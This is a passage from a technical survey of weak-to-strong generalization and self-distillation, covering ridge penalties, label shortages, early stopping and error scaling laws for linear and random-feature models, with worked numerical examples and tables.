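A negative weight can play the same part in self-distillation. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, study a student that reuses the teacher's inputs, penalty and true labels. If y holds the true labels and ŷ the teacher's predictions for the same inputs, the student fits the mixed labels

(1 − ξ)y + ξŷ.

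With ξ = 0 the student equals the teacher, and with ξ = 1 it learns only from the teacher's predictions. A negative ξ moves the training labels past the true labels, away from the teacher's predictions. If a house's true price is 10 and the teacher predicts 6, ξ = −0.5 gives a training label of 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 12. The ridge penalty then shrinks the student's prediction back towards the true price.

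Dang and colleagues derive the best weight,

ξ = −λR′(λ)/(2D),

where R′(λ) is the slope of the teacher's test error as its penalty λ increases, and D is the mean squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of the student with ξ = 1. At the best weight, the student's test error is lower than the teacher's by λ²R′(λ)²/(4D). The student therefore gains whenever a small change in the teacher's penalty would have changed its test error, provided that D is not zero.

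The formula works because a second ridge fit on the same inputs changes the predictions in the same direction as a small increase in λ. The best ξ is therefore positive if a larger penalty would have helped the teacher, and negative if a smaller one would have. This requires no assumptions about the data distribution and also holds when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

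The over-penalised teacher has an excess error of 0.562. With the best ξ, about −1.54, the student's excess error is 0.421, slightly better than the 0.438 that a fresh-input student achieves with unlimited weak labels. In the same setting, a self-distilled student has an excess error of 0.50 even when the teacher's penalty is almost infinite and its predictions are all close to zero.

These results do not transfer directly to weak-to-strong learning, where the student has no true labels to mix with the teacher's. Dang and colleagues also consider mixing the teacher's predictions with those of a student trained on fresh inputs. The best such mixture is never better than self-distillation on the original inputs if the features have equal variance, the target has no preferred direction, and there are as many fresh inputs as original ones. They leave open what happens with many more fresh inputs.

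Self-distillation cannot beat the best-tuned ridge model if the target is equally aligned with all directions, but real targets may align more with some than others. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, the best self-distilled model beat the best ridge model on blog-comment and air-quality data, but not on crime statistics or image features from a pretrained network.

Repeating self-distillation gives the student more freedom. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) analyse ridge regression on fixed inputs, with the true labels available in every round. Each round adds another mixing weight. After k rounds, the estimate in each direction is the original ridge estimate multiplied by a polynomial of degree k in that direction's shrinkage factor. If the inputs vary in r directions and no two have the same variance, r rounds are enough to choose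 a separate multiplier for every direction.

This freedom helps most when the target lies entirely along the direction of highest variance, because the student can keep that direction and remove the noise from all the others. For some problems of this kind, Pareek and colleagues prove that r rounds reach an excess error of at most σ²/n, while ordinary ridge regression has an excess error of at least 0.98rσ²/n at any penalty. With 100 directions (r = 100), the two differ by a factor of about 98. On real regression data, they report reductions in test error of up to 47%. But choosing the multipliers requires information about the target, which they get from true labels held back for validation.

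### A penalty that fits the target

A student may also have such information from earlier training. Moniri and Hassani represent it by a direction v that is correlated with the true coefficients. The student's penalty is much weaker along v than in all other directions, and they call this weighted ridge regression. The student minimises

(1/m)‖Zb_t − Zb‖² + λ_s‖Γ⁻¹b‖², with Γ = I + d·vvᵀ,

where v has length 1 and Z holds the student's inputs. With 500 features, the penalty along v is 501², or about 250,000, times weaker than elsewhere. The student therefore keeps almost all of the teacher's coefficient along v and shrinks the rest.

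Let ζ be the absolute correlation between v and β. Compared with an ordinary ridge student with the same λ_s, the weaker penalty along v lowers the error by a further

ζ²(2E[R]B(1 − B) + E[R²]B²).

The target has a component of size ζ along v, which the teacher's own penalty shrinks to ζB. With unlimited weak labels, an ordinary ridge student would shrink this component again, while the weighted student keeps it at ζB, and the formula is the resulting difference in squared error.

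The extra term is never negative, so a student can now beat a well-tuned or even an over-penalised teacher. Moniri and Hassani simulate a tuned teacher with 500 features, 2,000 true labels, 2,000 weak labels and σ² = 1. The teacher's best penalty is 0.25, which gives it an excess error of 0.236. For the correlations they tried, their formula gives the following results at the student's best penalty:

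| Correlation ζ | Best λ_s | Student's excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.225 |
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 0.173 |
| 0.98 | 7 | 0.089 |

The best penalty on everything else gets stronger as the direction improves. Moniri and Hassani write that the student never outperforms the teacher when the correlation is small, but by their formula, if weak labels outnumber features, any correlation above zero gives some gain at a small enough penalty. The gain may be hard to see in a plot. At a correlation of 0.68, the total test error, including the noise, falls only from 1.236 to 1.225.

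Weighted ridge regression is the same as ordinary ridge regression on rescaled features. Weakening the penalty along v is equivalent to increasing the feature variance in that direction. The weighted student therefore resembles the student models in Wu and Sahai, whose features had high variance in the relevant directions. The posterior-mean limit does not apply to the weighted student, because v contains information about β that was not in the teacher's data.

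This linear model takes the direction v as given and does not cover how the student acquired it. The closer v is to the direction of β, the less the student has to learn from the teacher. If v points exactly along β, the best penalty is infinite, and the student keeps only the part of the teacher's rule that lies along v. The 2,000 weak labels then determine only the length of the coefficient vector, and the excess error is 0.236², or 0.056.

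## Can the student gain with no penalty and the teacher's own features?

A student with no ridge penalty and the teacher's own features can beat its teacher, but only if it has fewer weak labels than features. With at least as many labels as features, it copies the teacher exactly, as the first section showed.

With fewer than d labels, the student is the minimum-norm interpolator. Suppose the teacher has coefficients (3, 1) and the only fresh input is (1, 1). The weak label is 4, and the student's coefficients are (2, 2). In general the student learns b_s = Pb_t, where P is the projection onto the directions that its m inputs span. It loses what the teacher learned in the other d − m directions. Whether this helps depends on how much of what it loses was error.

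### Equal variances

Start with the model of the previous section, where all d features have variance 1 and the true coefficients β have squared length 1. As before, A is the teacher's squared norm and B its overlap with the truth. The student's inputs favour no direction, so on average the projection keeps a fraction m/d of both quantities. The expected excess errors are

teacher: A − 2B + 1,

student: (m/d)A − 2(m/d)B + 1,

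and the student's error minus the teacher's is

(1 − m/d)(2B − A).

This is negative only if A is above 2B, which means the teacher's excess error is above 1. The student therefore gains only if the teacher is worse than always predicting zero.

For example, a ridgeless teacher with two true labels per feature has B = 1 and A = 1 + σ². If the noise variance σ² is 2, the teacher's excess error is 2, and a student with m = d/2 lowers it to 1.5. If σ² is 0.5, the same student raises the error from 0.5 to 0.75.

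The error here changes linearly with the number of weak labels, m, so no intermediate number is best. If the teacher is worse than predicting zero, the student does best with no labels, in which case it predicts zero. If the teacher is better than predicting zero, the student does best with at least d labels, in which case it copies the teacher.

### Unequal variances

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that the picture changes when the features have unequal variances. The teacher is the minimum-norm interpolator of n noisy true labels, with n below d. The student is the minimum-norm interpolator of m weak labels. The feature covariance has eigenvalues i^(−α), and the true coefficients are random, with variance 1 in every direction. (The paper also states that equal variances rule out a gain. That holds for its own scaling, in which the signal grows with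 the number of features and the noise does not, but the example above shows that it does not hold in general.)

The student now keeps more of the teacher's rule in high-variance directions. In a large problem, it keeps on average a fraction

s/(s + κ)

of the teacher's coefficient in a direction with variance s, where κ is the number that makes these fractions add up to m. This is the shrinkage factor of a ridge student with penalty κ and unlimited weak labels. A shortage of labels therefore acts as a penalty, and the fewer the labels, the stronger the penalty.

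It also has a side effect that a penalty does not. The part of the teacher's rule that the student fails to learn still contributes to the weak labels, and the student fits this contribution with the wrong coefficients, as if it were label noise. This adds error equal to g/(1 − g) times the variance of the unlearned part, where g is the sum of the squared fractions divided by m.

When labels are few compared with features, g is close to (α − 1)/α, and g/(1 − g) is close to α − 1. In this case, the student adds about α − 1 units of new error for each unit of teacher error it removes, so it has less error than the teacher if α is below 2. The same factor, α − 1, appeared in the second section, where a ridgeless model with these eigenvalues and unlimited features had an excess error of (α − 1)σ². The student overfits the unlearned part of the teacher's rule just as the teacher overfitted the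 noise in the true labels.

Dropping low-variance directions loses little signal. The true coefficients are equally large in every direction, so the signal in direction i has variance i^(−α), and the total signal variance beyond the first m directions shrinks as m grows. The noise in the teacher's coefficients does not shrink in this way.

### How many weak labels are best

The main theorem covers values of α between 1 and 1 + √2, or about 2.41. It assumes noisy true labels and lets d, n and m grow in fixed proportion:

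- If α is at most 2, the student gains for every ratio m/d below 1.
- If α is above 2, the student gains only if m/d is above a critical value, which depends on α and on d/n.

The gain is proportional to σ². If the true labels have no noise, the student does slightly worse than the teacher at any finite size, because all it discards is signal.

For α = 2 and twice as many features as true labels, the paper's formulas give an excess error of 1.90σ² for the teacher. The table shows the student's error, from the same formulas, as a percentage of that.

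| Weak labels per feature (m/d) | Teacher error kept | New error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 37% | 43% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 20% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 84% | 8% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

An intermediate number of labels is best because more labels let the student copy more of the teacher's noise but also reduce the student's error from misfitting.

The theorem also covers the case where the number of weak labels, m, stays fixed while d and n grow. With α below 2 and little noise, a student with one weak label does worse than its teacher and needs some minimum number of labels to do better. The lost signal falls as m^(−(α−1)), while the benefit from dropped noise settles at a constant proportional to σ², so the minimum grows as σ² shrinks. For α = 1.8, halving σ² raises the minimum by a factor of about 2.4. With α between 2 and 2.5 and little noise, no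 fixed number of weak labels is enough.

Simulations with 400 features and 200 true labels support the formulas. For σ² = 0.5 and α = 1.8, the predicted minimum for a positive gain was about 15 weak labels, and the measured gain turned positive at about 17. For α = 2.2, the predicted minimum was 34 and the measured minimum was 38.

With σ² = 2 and α = 2.2, the student gained with up to two or three weak labels, lost with more, and gained again from about 29. The gain with very few labels has the same cause as in the equal-variance case. This teacher is worse than always predicting zero, so a student with two labels beats it by predicting values close to zero.

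These results rest on deterministic equivalents, which are non-random formulas that a random error approaches in large problems. The paper does not bound the difference between the formulas and the actual error at a given problem size. For a fixed number of weak labels, it also has to assume that the formulas hold outside the range where earlier work established them.

### A student with more features

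The paper's other model gives the student more features than the teacher. Of the d inputs, k have variance 1 and determine the target. The rest have low variance and are irrelevant. Each model receives only random linear combinations of the inputs, N_t for the teacher and N_s for the student. The teacher has unlimited noiseless true labels, so it errs only because it has too few random features. The student is again trained without a penalty.

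If both m and N_s exceed d, the student copies the teacher as before. It can gain only if at least one is below d. Both must also exceed k, or the student cannot recover the signal. The paper calls the smaller of m and N_s the active bottleneck. The theorem also implies that the student needs more random features than the teacher.

In one simulated setting, d is 400, k is 20, the teacher has 16 random features and the student has 320. According to the theorem, the student gains when the number of weak labels, m, is between 45 and 143, loses between 144 and 648, and gains again above 648. The loss is greatest near m = 320, where the student has as many labels as features and its coefficients become very sensitive to anything it cannot fit. In the lower range, the shortage of labels filters the teacher's error. Above 648, the limited number of features filters it, and extra labels only help.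 The simulations matched these predictions except close to m = 320, where the results varied widely.

The teacher's 16 random features cannot represent all 20 relevant inputs, so it misses about a fifth of the target's variance. The weak labels contain no information about the missing part, so the student cannot recover it. The student gains only by removing the weight that the teacher's features happen to place on irrelevant inputs. The theorem proves only that the student gains, not by how much. It fixes the total variance of the irrelevant inputs, so the error the student can remove, and therefore the gain, shrinks roughly as 1/d when all the quantities grow together.

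### When a teacher's labels beat true labels

The minimum-norm student distorts whatever it learns, so true labels may not be the best labels for it. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, ask which teacher would be best if a researcher could choose its coefficients freely. They call such a teacher a surrogate. They compare the surrogate's student with a student trained on true labels for the same number of inputs, rather than with the surrogate itself.

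Let r be the fraction s/(s + κ) that the student keeps in a given direction, and let g be as above. The best surrogate multiplies the true coefficient in that direction by

r / (r² + (1 − r)² g/(1 − g)).

The multiplier is above 1 exactly when r is above g. Keeping a direction adds (1 − r)²/(1 − g) times its signal variance to the student's error, and dropping it adds the signal variance itself. If a researcher can only keep or drop each direction, dropping is therefore better when (1 − r)² is above 1 − g.

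For eigenvalues i^(−2) and many more features than labels, g is 1/2, and the rules give:

| Fraction r the student keeps | Best multiplier | Keep or drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.10 | keep |
| 0.7 | 1.21 | keep |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | keep |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | keep |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | drop |

With 200 labels, the best surrogate enlarges about the first 127 coefficients to compensate for the student's shrinkage, and shrinks the others. A surrogate that can only keep or drop directions keeps about the first 198 and drops the rest, removing patterns that the student would mostly misfit.

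If all features have equal variance, the best surrogate is the ground truth. The same holds if the student has more labels than features, because it then has no built-in shrinkage to correct.

The best surrogate can lower the student's error by about 38% compared with true labels, and dropping directions alone can lower it by about 36%. These figures assume no label noise, unlimited features, eigenvalues of i^(−2), and a signal variance of i^(−1.5) in direction i. The exponents are from one of Ildiz and colleagues' simulations.

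But the percentages are the same for every large m, so the error still falls as 1/√m. Ildiz and colleagues prove a general version for power laws: if the signal variance falls as i^(−c), the error falls as m^(−(c−1)) or m^(−2α), whichever is slower, whether the student trains on true labels or on the best surrogate's. No choice of teacher can improve the exponent for this ridgeless student, although Wu and colleagues show that a student with a ridge penalty can improve on its teacher's exponent. Ildiz and colleagues prove their error formula, with an explicit bound, for eigenvalues that stay between fixed limits. Power-law eigenvalues eventually fall below any such limit, so the result on exponents uses the formula outside the range where it is proved.

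A student trained on a surrogate's labels can do better than one trained on true labels and still do worse than the surrogate, its teacher. If the surrogate's coefficients are exact in the directions it keeps, its only error is the signal in the directions it drops. Its student has that error too, plus its own error in the kept directions. In the example, the surrogate's error is 0.48 and its student's is 0.64, relative to an error of 1 for the student trained on true labels.

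Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on CIFAR-10 images labelled by three small convolutional networks. The student beat its teacher each time but never matched the same network trained on true labels. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that the small networks do not select features as the theory prescribes. The experiment therefore shows an ordinary weak-to-strong gain, but does not confirm that a teacher's labels can beat true ones.

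### Fewer labels or a ridge penalty?

A shortage of weak labels shrinks the teacher's coefficients in the same pattern as a ridge penalty, but it leaves the student with a larger error. In the earlier table for α = 2, a ridge student with unlimited weak labels and the same effective penalty would have only the error listed as "teacher error kept". At m/d = 0.25, that is 37% of the teacher's error, compared with 79% for the student with too few labels.

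The penalty can also be much stronger before the misfit outweighs the benefit. The next table uses the same large-problem formulas for 400 features with eigenvalues i^(−2), 200 true labels and σ² = 0.5. The penalties are approximately optimal for a loss averaged over examples.

| Model | Excess error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting zero | 1.64 |
| Ridgeless teacher | 0.96 |
| Student, 100 weak labels, no penalty | 0.77 |
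| Student, 100 weak labels, λ_s = 0.014 | 0.20 |
| Student, unlimited weak labels, λ_s = 0.007 | 0.13 |
| Teacher with its best penalty, λ_t = 0.0025 | 0.08 |

Without a penalty, this student does close to its best with 100 weak labels. Adding a penalty at that number removes most of the remaining error, because the student no longer has to fit the part of the teacher's rule that it cannot learn. With the penalty, using more labels reduces the error rather than increasing it.

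The tuned teacher still does best, which follows from the posterior-mean argument in the previous section when the true coefficients favour no direction. The unpenalised student's gain depends on the teacher having badly overfitted its own labels. The best m, like the best λ_s, cannot be determined from the weak labels alone.

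## Does stopping training early do the work of a ridge penalty?

Early stopping has much the same effect as a ridge penalty, because it also shrinks the student's coefficients most in low-variance directions. It separates the directions it keeps from those it suppresses more sharply than a ridge penalty does. Whether this makes it better or worse depends on which directions contain the teacher's errors.

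### Two filters side by side

Suppose the student has unlimited weak labels, starts with all its coefficients at zero and minimises half the mean squared error by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. In a direction with variance s, its coefficient approaches the teacher's at a rate of s times the remaining gap. By time t, the student has therefore learned a fraction

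1 − e^(−st)

of the teacher's coefficient, where a ridge student keeps s/(s + λ_s). The table compares the two for λ_s = 1/t.

| s × t | Ridge keeps | Early stopping keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 99.995% |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) point out in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* that no single ridge penalty makes the two columns equal for every s. Early stopping is equivalent to a ridge penalty that varies by direction, with strength s/(e^(st) − 1). This strength is close to 1/t in low-variance directions, falls to 0.16/t at st = 3, and is almost zero in high-variance directions.

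For a model trained on true labels with independent noise, the difference between early stopping and ridge regression matters little. Ali and colleagues prove that the error of the coefficients after training for time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. If the true coefficients favour no direction and both methods are optimally tuned, the ratio of their average errors is between 1 and 1.22. It cannot be below 1 because ridge regression gives the posterior mean in that case.

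The difference between early stopping and ridge can be larger when the student trains on a teacher's labels. In the two-direction example from the section on inherited errors, the target lies in a direction with variance 1, and the teacher has an excess error of 1 in a second direction. If the second direction has variance 0.04, the best ridge student has an excess error of 0.056. The best early-stopped student, at t = 2.8, has 0.015, because it has learned 94% of the target by the time it has copied 11% of the teacher's error. If the second direction has variance 4, the student learns the teacher's error before the target. The best early-stopped student then has an excess error of 0.93, slightly worse than the best ridge student's 0.89.

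### A teacher whose only fault is its size

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the order of learning favours the student. Teacher and student are both random-feature models with the same kind of features, but the student is much wider. The teacher trains on unlimited, noiseless true labels, so its error comes only from having too few features. The student trains on the teacher's predictions by gradient flow from zero and stops early.

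With the ReLU activation, each random feature is zero on one side of a plane and rises linearly on the other, so it responds partly to a linear trend in the inputs and partly to more complicated patterns. To fit a linear target, the teacher has to combine its features so that the complicated patterns cancel. A narrow teacher has too few features to cancel them fully, and the patterns left over are its error. In a very wide student, simple patterns correspond to high-variance directions and complicated ones to low-variance directions. The student therefore learns the target first and the teacher's leftover patterns much later.

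If training continues indefinitely, the fraction 1 − e^(−st) approaches 1 in every direction. In the limit, a student wide enough to represent the teacher's function reproduces it, including its errors.

Medvedev and colleagues study ReLU features with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and targets that are polynomials of degree k. They prove, under a universality assumption explained below, that if the teacher's width is at least of order d^(2k), a student stopped at the right time has an error of at most the order of the teacher's error to the power 1.49. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of at most about 0.001. For networks with a linear activation and suitably unequal feature variances, they prove without that assumption that the student's error can be as low as the order of the teacher's error squared, which would turn 0.01 into 0.0001.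 Their simulations gave exponents of 1.85 and 2.03.

### The quadratic limit

The square is also the limit. Measure errors as fractions of the target's variance and let L be the teacher's error. The teacher is the best function it can represent, so its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. Its function must then consist of

- the target multiplied by 1 − L, which contributes L² to its error;
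- a remainder that is uncorrelated with the target and contributes L(1 − L).

The two contributions add up to the teacher's error, L. A student that removed all of the remainder and nothing else would have an error of L². This happens in the example from Xue and colleagues, where the teacher's error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16.

Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is never below 0.75L². The proof requires that the student could not fit the teacher better by multiplying all its predictions by a constant between 0 and 1. Ridge regression and gradient flow from zero both meet this condition with unlimited weak labels. Geometrically, the condition places the student's function inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher's function. The smallest possible squared distance from the target to this ball is

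¼(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²,

which is close to L² when L is small and equals 0.75L² at L = 2/3.

Medvedev and colleagues conclude that the student's error can approach zero only if the teacher's does, even if the student's features come from pretraining. If the teacher's error is 0.9, for example, the student's cannot be below 0.61. For a chain of students, each trained on the labels of the one before, the lower bound on the error is weaker, at 0.25L².

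The limit requires the student's output weights to start at zero and the teacher to be the best function it can represent. A student that starts from pretrained output weights may already be close to the target before it sees a weak label. A teacher that has overfitted noisy labels fails the second condition. In the ridge section, a ridgeless teacher with an excess error of 1.00 had a student with an excess error of 0.50, which is below the limit of 0.75.

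The limit applies to squared error, not to the fraction of wrong signs, so it is consistent with Wu and Sahai's result that a student can be accurate even though its teacher is close to guessing. Their student's squared error stays close to that of always predicting zero, even when it gets nearly every sign right.

### How long to train

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculate the student's error at every stopping time. They use the same set-up as Medvedev and colleagues, with an infinitely wide student.

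In their formulas, the teacher's limited width m acts much as a shortage of weak labels did in the previous section. On average over its random features, the teacher keeps a fraction s/(s + ν) of the target in a direction with variance s, where ν is the number that makes these fractions add up to m. If the whole target lies in directions with variance s₁, the teacher's error is L = ν/(s₁ + ν), and the student's error at time t is the sum of

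bias: (L + (1 − L)e^(−s₁t))²,

variance: L(1 − L) × the average of (1 − e^(−st))² over all directions.

Each direction's weight in the average is proportional to s/(s + ν)². The bias falls from 1 to L² as the student learns the target. The variance, which comes from the teacher's random features, rises from 0 to L(1 − L) as the student fits the rest of the teacher's output. At the end of training they sum to L, the teacher's error. The student has a lower error than the teacher if training stops after the bias has fallen and before the variance has risen.

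On a sphere, any function splits into parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, called spherical harmonics. Linear functions have degree 1, and products of two different coordinates have degree 2. For a wide ReLU network, each direction of degree k has variance of order d^(−k−1), so the student needs about d times as long to learn degree 2 as degree 1. For a target of a single degree k and a teacher of width d^α, with α above k, Oliveira and Paquette find that

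- the teacher's error is of order d^(−(α−k));
- the student's error, at a suitable stopping time, is of the order of its square.

For example, suppose d is 10,000, the target is linear and the teacher's width is d^1.5, or one million. Ignoring constants, the teacher's error is d^(−0.5) = 0.01 and the student's is 0.0001.

The next table shows this student at different points in training, with time t in units of 1/s₁. We assume the teacher's remainder is entirely of degree 2, so the remainder's directions have 1/10,000 of the target's variance. The last column shows the result of ridge regression on the same weak labels with penalty λ_s = 1/t.

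| Time t | Bias | Variance | Early-stopped student's error | Ridge student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | below 0.000001 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | below 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0041 | 0.0026 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 |

The best ridge student, with a penalty of about 1/500, has an error of 0.00017. Both methods therefore remove more than 98% of the teacher's error. Any stopping time between about 10 and several hundred gives nearly the lowest error here. The ridge penalty needs a more precise choice, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the remainder also shrinks the target noticeably.

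ReLU features contain degrees 0 and 1 and all even degrees, while tanh features contain only odd degrees. With tanh features, the next degree learned after a linear target is therefore 3, which takes about d² times as long to learn, so the range of good stopping times is wider than with ReLU. The quadratic gain is the same for any activation whose features contain the target's degree and some degree above α.

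### What the ReLU results assume

Oliveira and Paquette derive their error formulas for Gaussian features. To apply them to ReLU networks, they assume Gaussian universality, which here means that the ratio of the actual error to the formula for Gaussian features with the same covariance tends to 1 as d grows, for both the teacher and the student. They have not proved this for two-stage training, where the student's labels depend on the teacher's random features. In their simulations with 8, 16 and 28 input dimensions, the errors closely matched the formulas.

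Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker bound without the assumption. It compares the student directly with the actual teacher, holds with high probability at finite width, and also covers the case where d is fixed and the teacher grows. They use universality only to express the bound as a power of the teacher's error.

Their bound shows a gain only when the teacher's width is above about d^(2k), whereas the formulas of Oliveira and Paquette show one for any width d^α with α above k. The example with a million features lies between these two thresholds, since d² is 100 million. At a width of d³ and a linear target, both analyses predict a gain. The bound gives a student error of at most d^(−3), up to logarithmic factors, and the formulas give d^(−4).

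### When the gain shrinks

Stopping too late reduces the gain in stages. Suppose the target has degree 2 and the teacher has width d⁵, so its error is of order d^(−3). Oliveira and Paquette then find the following errors for a student that stops once it has learned all parts up to a given degree:

| Highest degree learned | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | order 1 |
| 2 | d^(−6) |
| 4 | d^(−5) |
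| 6 or more | d^(−3), the same order as the teacher's |

A student that continues to degree 4 still gains, but it has copied the part of the teacher's remainder that has degree 4.

This causes a conflict if the target also has a small part of degree 4 that accounts for a fraction d^(−5) of its variance. The teacher can learn both parts, and its error is still of order d^(−3). A student that stops after degree 2 misses the small part, which leaves an error of order d^(−5). A student that continues to degree 4 learns the small part but also copies d^(−5) of the teacher's remainder. No stopping time gives an error of lower order than d^(−5), although either part alone would allow a quadratic gain. For d = 100 and ignoring constants, the teacher's error is 10^(−6), the best student's is 10^(−10), and a quadratic gain would have given 10^(−12).

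Oliveira and Paquette prove that, for any mixed target whose highest degree k is below α, a student that stops between k and α still has an error of lower order than the teacher's. They also state that the error falls by a factor of at least d^(α−k) throughout this range, which is too strong for late stops. In the table above, that factor would be d³, but the student that stops at degree 4 improves only by d².

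The gain is much smaller if part of the target is beyond the teacher's capacity. Reduce the teacher's width to d³, so that it can learn degree 2 but not degree 4, and let the degree-4 part account for a fraction c/d of the target's variance. The teacher's error is then of order 1/d, from two sources. The student can remove the error that the teacher makes on the degree-2 part, but the degree-4 part is almost absent from the weak labels. If each source contributes 0.01, the best student reduces the error from 0.02 to about 0.01. The gain is a constant factor however large d becomes, even though the teacher's error tends to zero. (Oliveira and Paquette disclose that language models generated these two mixed examples. The orders of magnitude can be checked directly from the variances.)

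*What Makes a Strong Model?* proves a similar limit for linear regression. Even with unlimited weak labels, the student cannot recover a part of the target that the teacher's features cannot represent. This is in line with the formula of Xue and colleagues.

### Fewer steps in linear regression

*What Makes a Strong Model?* mainly studies a teacher whose errors come from noise in its training rather than from a lack of features. The teacher and student both learn by one-pass stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for a single update of the coefficients. The number of training steps therefore equals the number of labels used, so a student that stops early uses fewer weak labels.

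The analysis divides the student's directions by variance at a cutoff. The student has had time to learn the directions above the cutoff, and it inherits the teacher's error there in full. Below the cutoff, it inherits at most a fraction of order δ² of the teacher's error, where δ is a small number that determines where the cutoff lies. The randomness of the student's own steps adds further error. Using more weak labels with smaller steps reduces this added error without moving the cutoff, because the cutoff depends on the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

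The proof that the student beats its teacher on average assumes that both models can represent every relevant direction, that the target lies entirely within a few high-variance directions, and that the number of weak labels is above some threshold. With a fixed step size, the gain fades with further training as the student also learns the low-variance directions. In the paper's calculations for targets with 1 to 50 directions, error is lowest partway through training, and the minimum is more pronounced when the target has fewer directions. Oh and colleagues report that overtraining can also reduce the gain in convolutional networks when data are abundant.

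The size of the gain depends on how few directions the target occupies. Suppose both models' eigenvalues fall as i^(−2), the teacher has n true labels and the target has k directions. Up to constants and logarithms, the paper's bounds are

teacher: n^(−1/2),

student: k^0.8 × n^(−0.9).

With 10,000 true labels, the teacher's bound is 0.01. The student's bound is 0.0016 when the target has ten directions and 0.00025 when it has one.

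This teacher has trained for too long. By the paper's bound for training on true labels, a teacher with steps small enough to learn only the target's k directions would have an error of order k/n. That is 0.001 for ten directions and 0.0001 for one, both lower than the student's bound. As with the ridge penalty, the student is correcting for regularisation that the teacher should have had. The narrow teacher of Medvedev and colleagues, by contrast, is already the best function its features allow, so no change to its training would remove the error that its student filters out.

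## Can weak-to-strong training change the rate at which error falls with data?

In random-feature ridge regression, a student's error can fall faster than its teacher's as the number of true labels grows, but only if the teacher had too weak a penalty or too few features. Wu and colleagues (not the Wu of Wu and Sahai) derive the conditions.

If a model's error is proportional to n^(−γ), where n is the number of true labels, γ is its error exponent. A student with half its teacher's error at every n has the same exponent as the teacher, and if that exponent is 1/2, the teacher could match the student by using four times as many labels. If the student's exponent is larger, the ratio of the teacher's error to the student's grows with n. Suppose the teacher's error is n^(−1/3) and the student's is n^(−2/3). With 1,000 true labels the errors are 0.1 and 0.01, and with a million they are 0.01 and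 0.0001. This teacher would need n² labels to match a student whose teacher had n.

The previous section ended with a case where the error bound fell as n^(−1/2) for the teacher and faster, as n^(−0.9), for an early-stopped student, but only for targets with few directions. Ildiz and colleagues found that no choice of teacher improves the exponent for a student trained without a penalty. Wu and colleagues add a ridge penalty at both stages and allow targets with infinitely many directions.

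### Power laws for the features and the target

The teacher has N_t random features and fits n noisy true labels with penalty λ_t. The student has N_s newly drawn random features of the same kind and fits the teacher's predictions on m new inputs with penalty λ_s. Both losses are sums over examples, so the penalties per example are λ_t/n and λ_s/m.

With infinitely many random features, the feature covariance would have a fixed list of eigenvalues. Wu and colleagues assume that these eigenvalues and the target both follow power laws:

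- the features have variance i^(−α) in direction i, with α above 1;
- the target has variance i^(−(1+2αr)) in direction i, with r above 0.

Statisticians call these the capacity and source conditions. A larger α concentrates the features' variance in fewer directions, and a larger r concentrates the target in the directions where the features vary most. For α = 2, the target's variance in direction i falls as i^(−3) if r = 0.5 and as i^(−5) if r = 1. When r is above 1/2, a rule whose coefficients have a finite squared norm can represent the target exactly.

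*Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (2021) estimates the exponents α and r for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and uses them to predict how fast the error of kernel regression falls as data increases. For r below 1, the predicted decay exponent is 2αr without label noise and 2αr/(1 + 2αr) with noise and a well-chosen penalty.

### How many directions each model learns

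Up to constant factors, the teacher learns the first K_t directions and the student the first K_s, where

K_t = min{(n/λ_t)^(1/α), n, N_t},

K_s = min{(m/λ_s)^(1/α), m, N_s}.

The first entry comes from the penalty. Ridge regression suppresses directions whose variance is below the penalty per example, and the variance i^(−α) drops below λ_t/n at i = (n/λ_t)^(1/α). The other two entries are there because a model cannot determine more coefficients than it has examples or features. Wu and colleagues measure each model's effective resolution by the exponents z_t and z_s, defined by K_t = n^(z_t) and K_s = n^(z_s).

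The teacher's error was already known from Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024), in *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*. If the teacher has enough features, its error has two parts. With R = min{r, 1} and noise variance σ², they are of order

bias: K_t^(−2αR),

variance: σ²K_t/n.

For r below 1, the bias is mostly the part of the target beyond direction K_t. The cap at r = 1 arises because a ridge penalty also shrinks the leading directions slightly. The variance is the usual error from estimating K_t coefficients from n examples. The teacher's exponent is therefore the smaller of 2αRz_t and 1 − z_t.

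A student with K_s at least as large as K_t keeps everything the teacher learned, including the noise, so its error is at least of the same order as the teacher's. If K_s is smaller than K_t and both models have enough features, the student's error consists of

bias: K_s^(−2αR),

variance: (σ²/n)(K_s + K_sK_t/m).

The variance has the same form as in the model of Dong and colleagues, with an overlap of K_s. The student copies the teacher's noise in the directions it learns, and only a fraction K_s/m of the rest of that noise.

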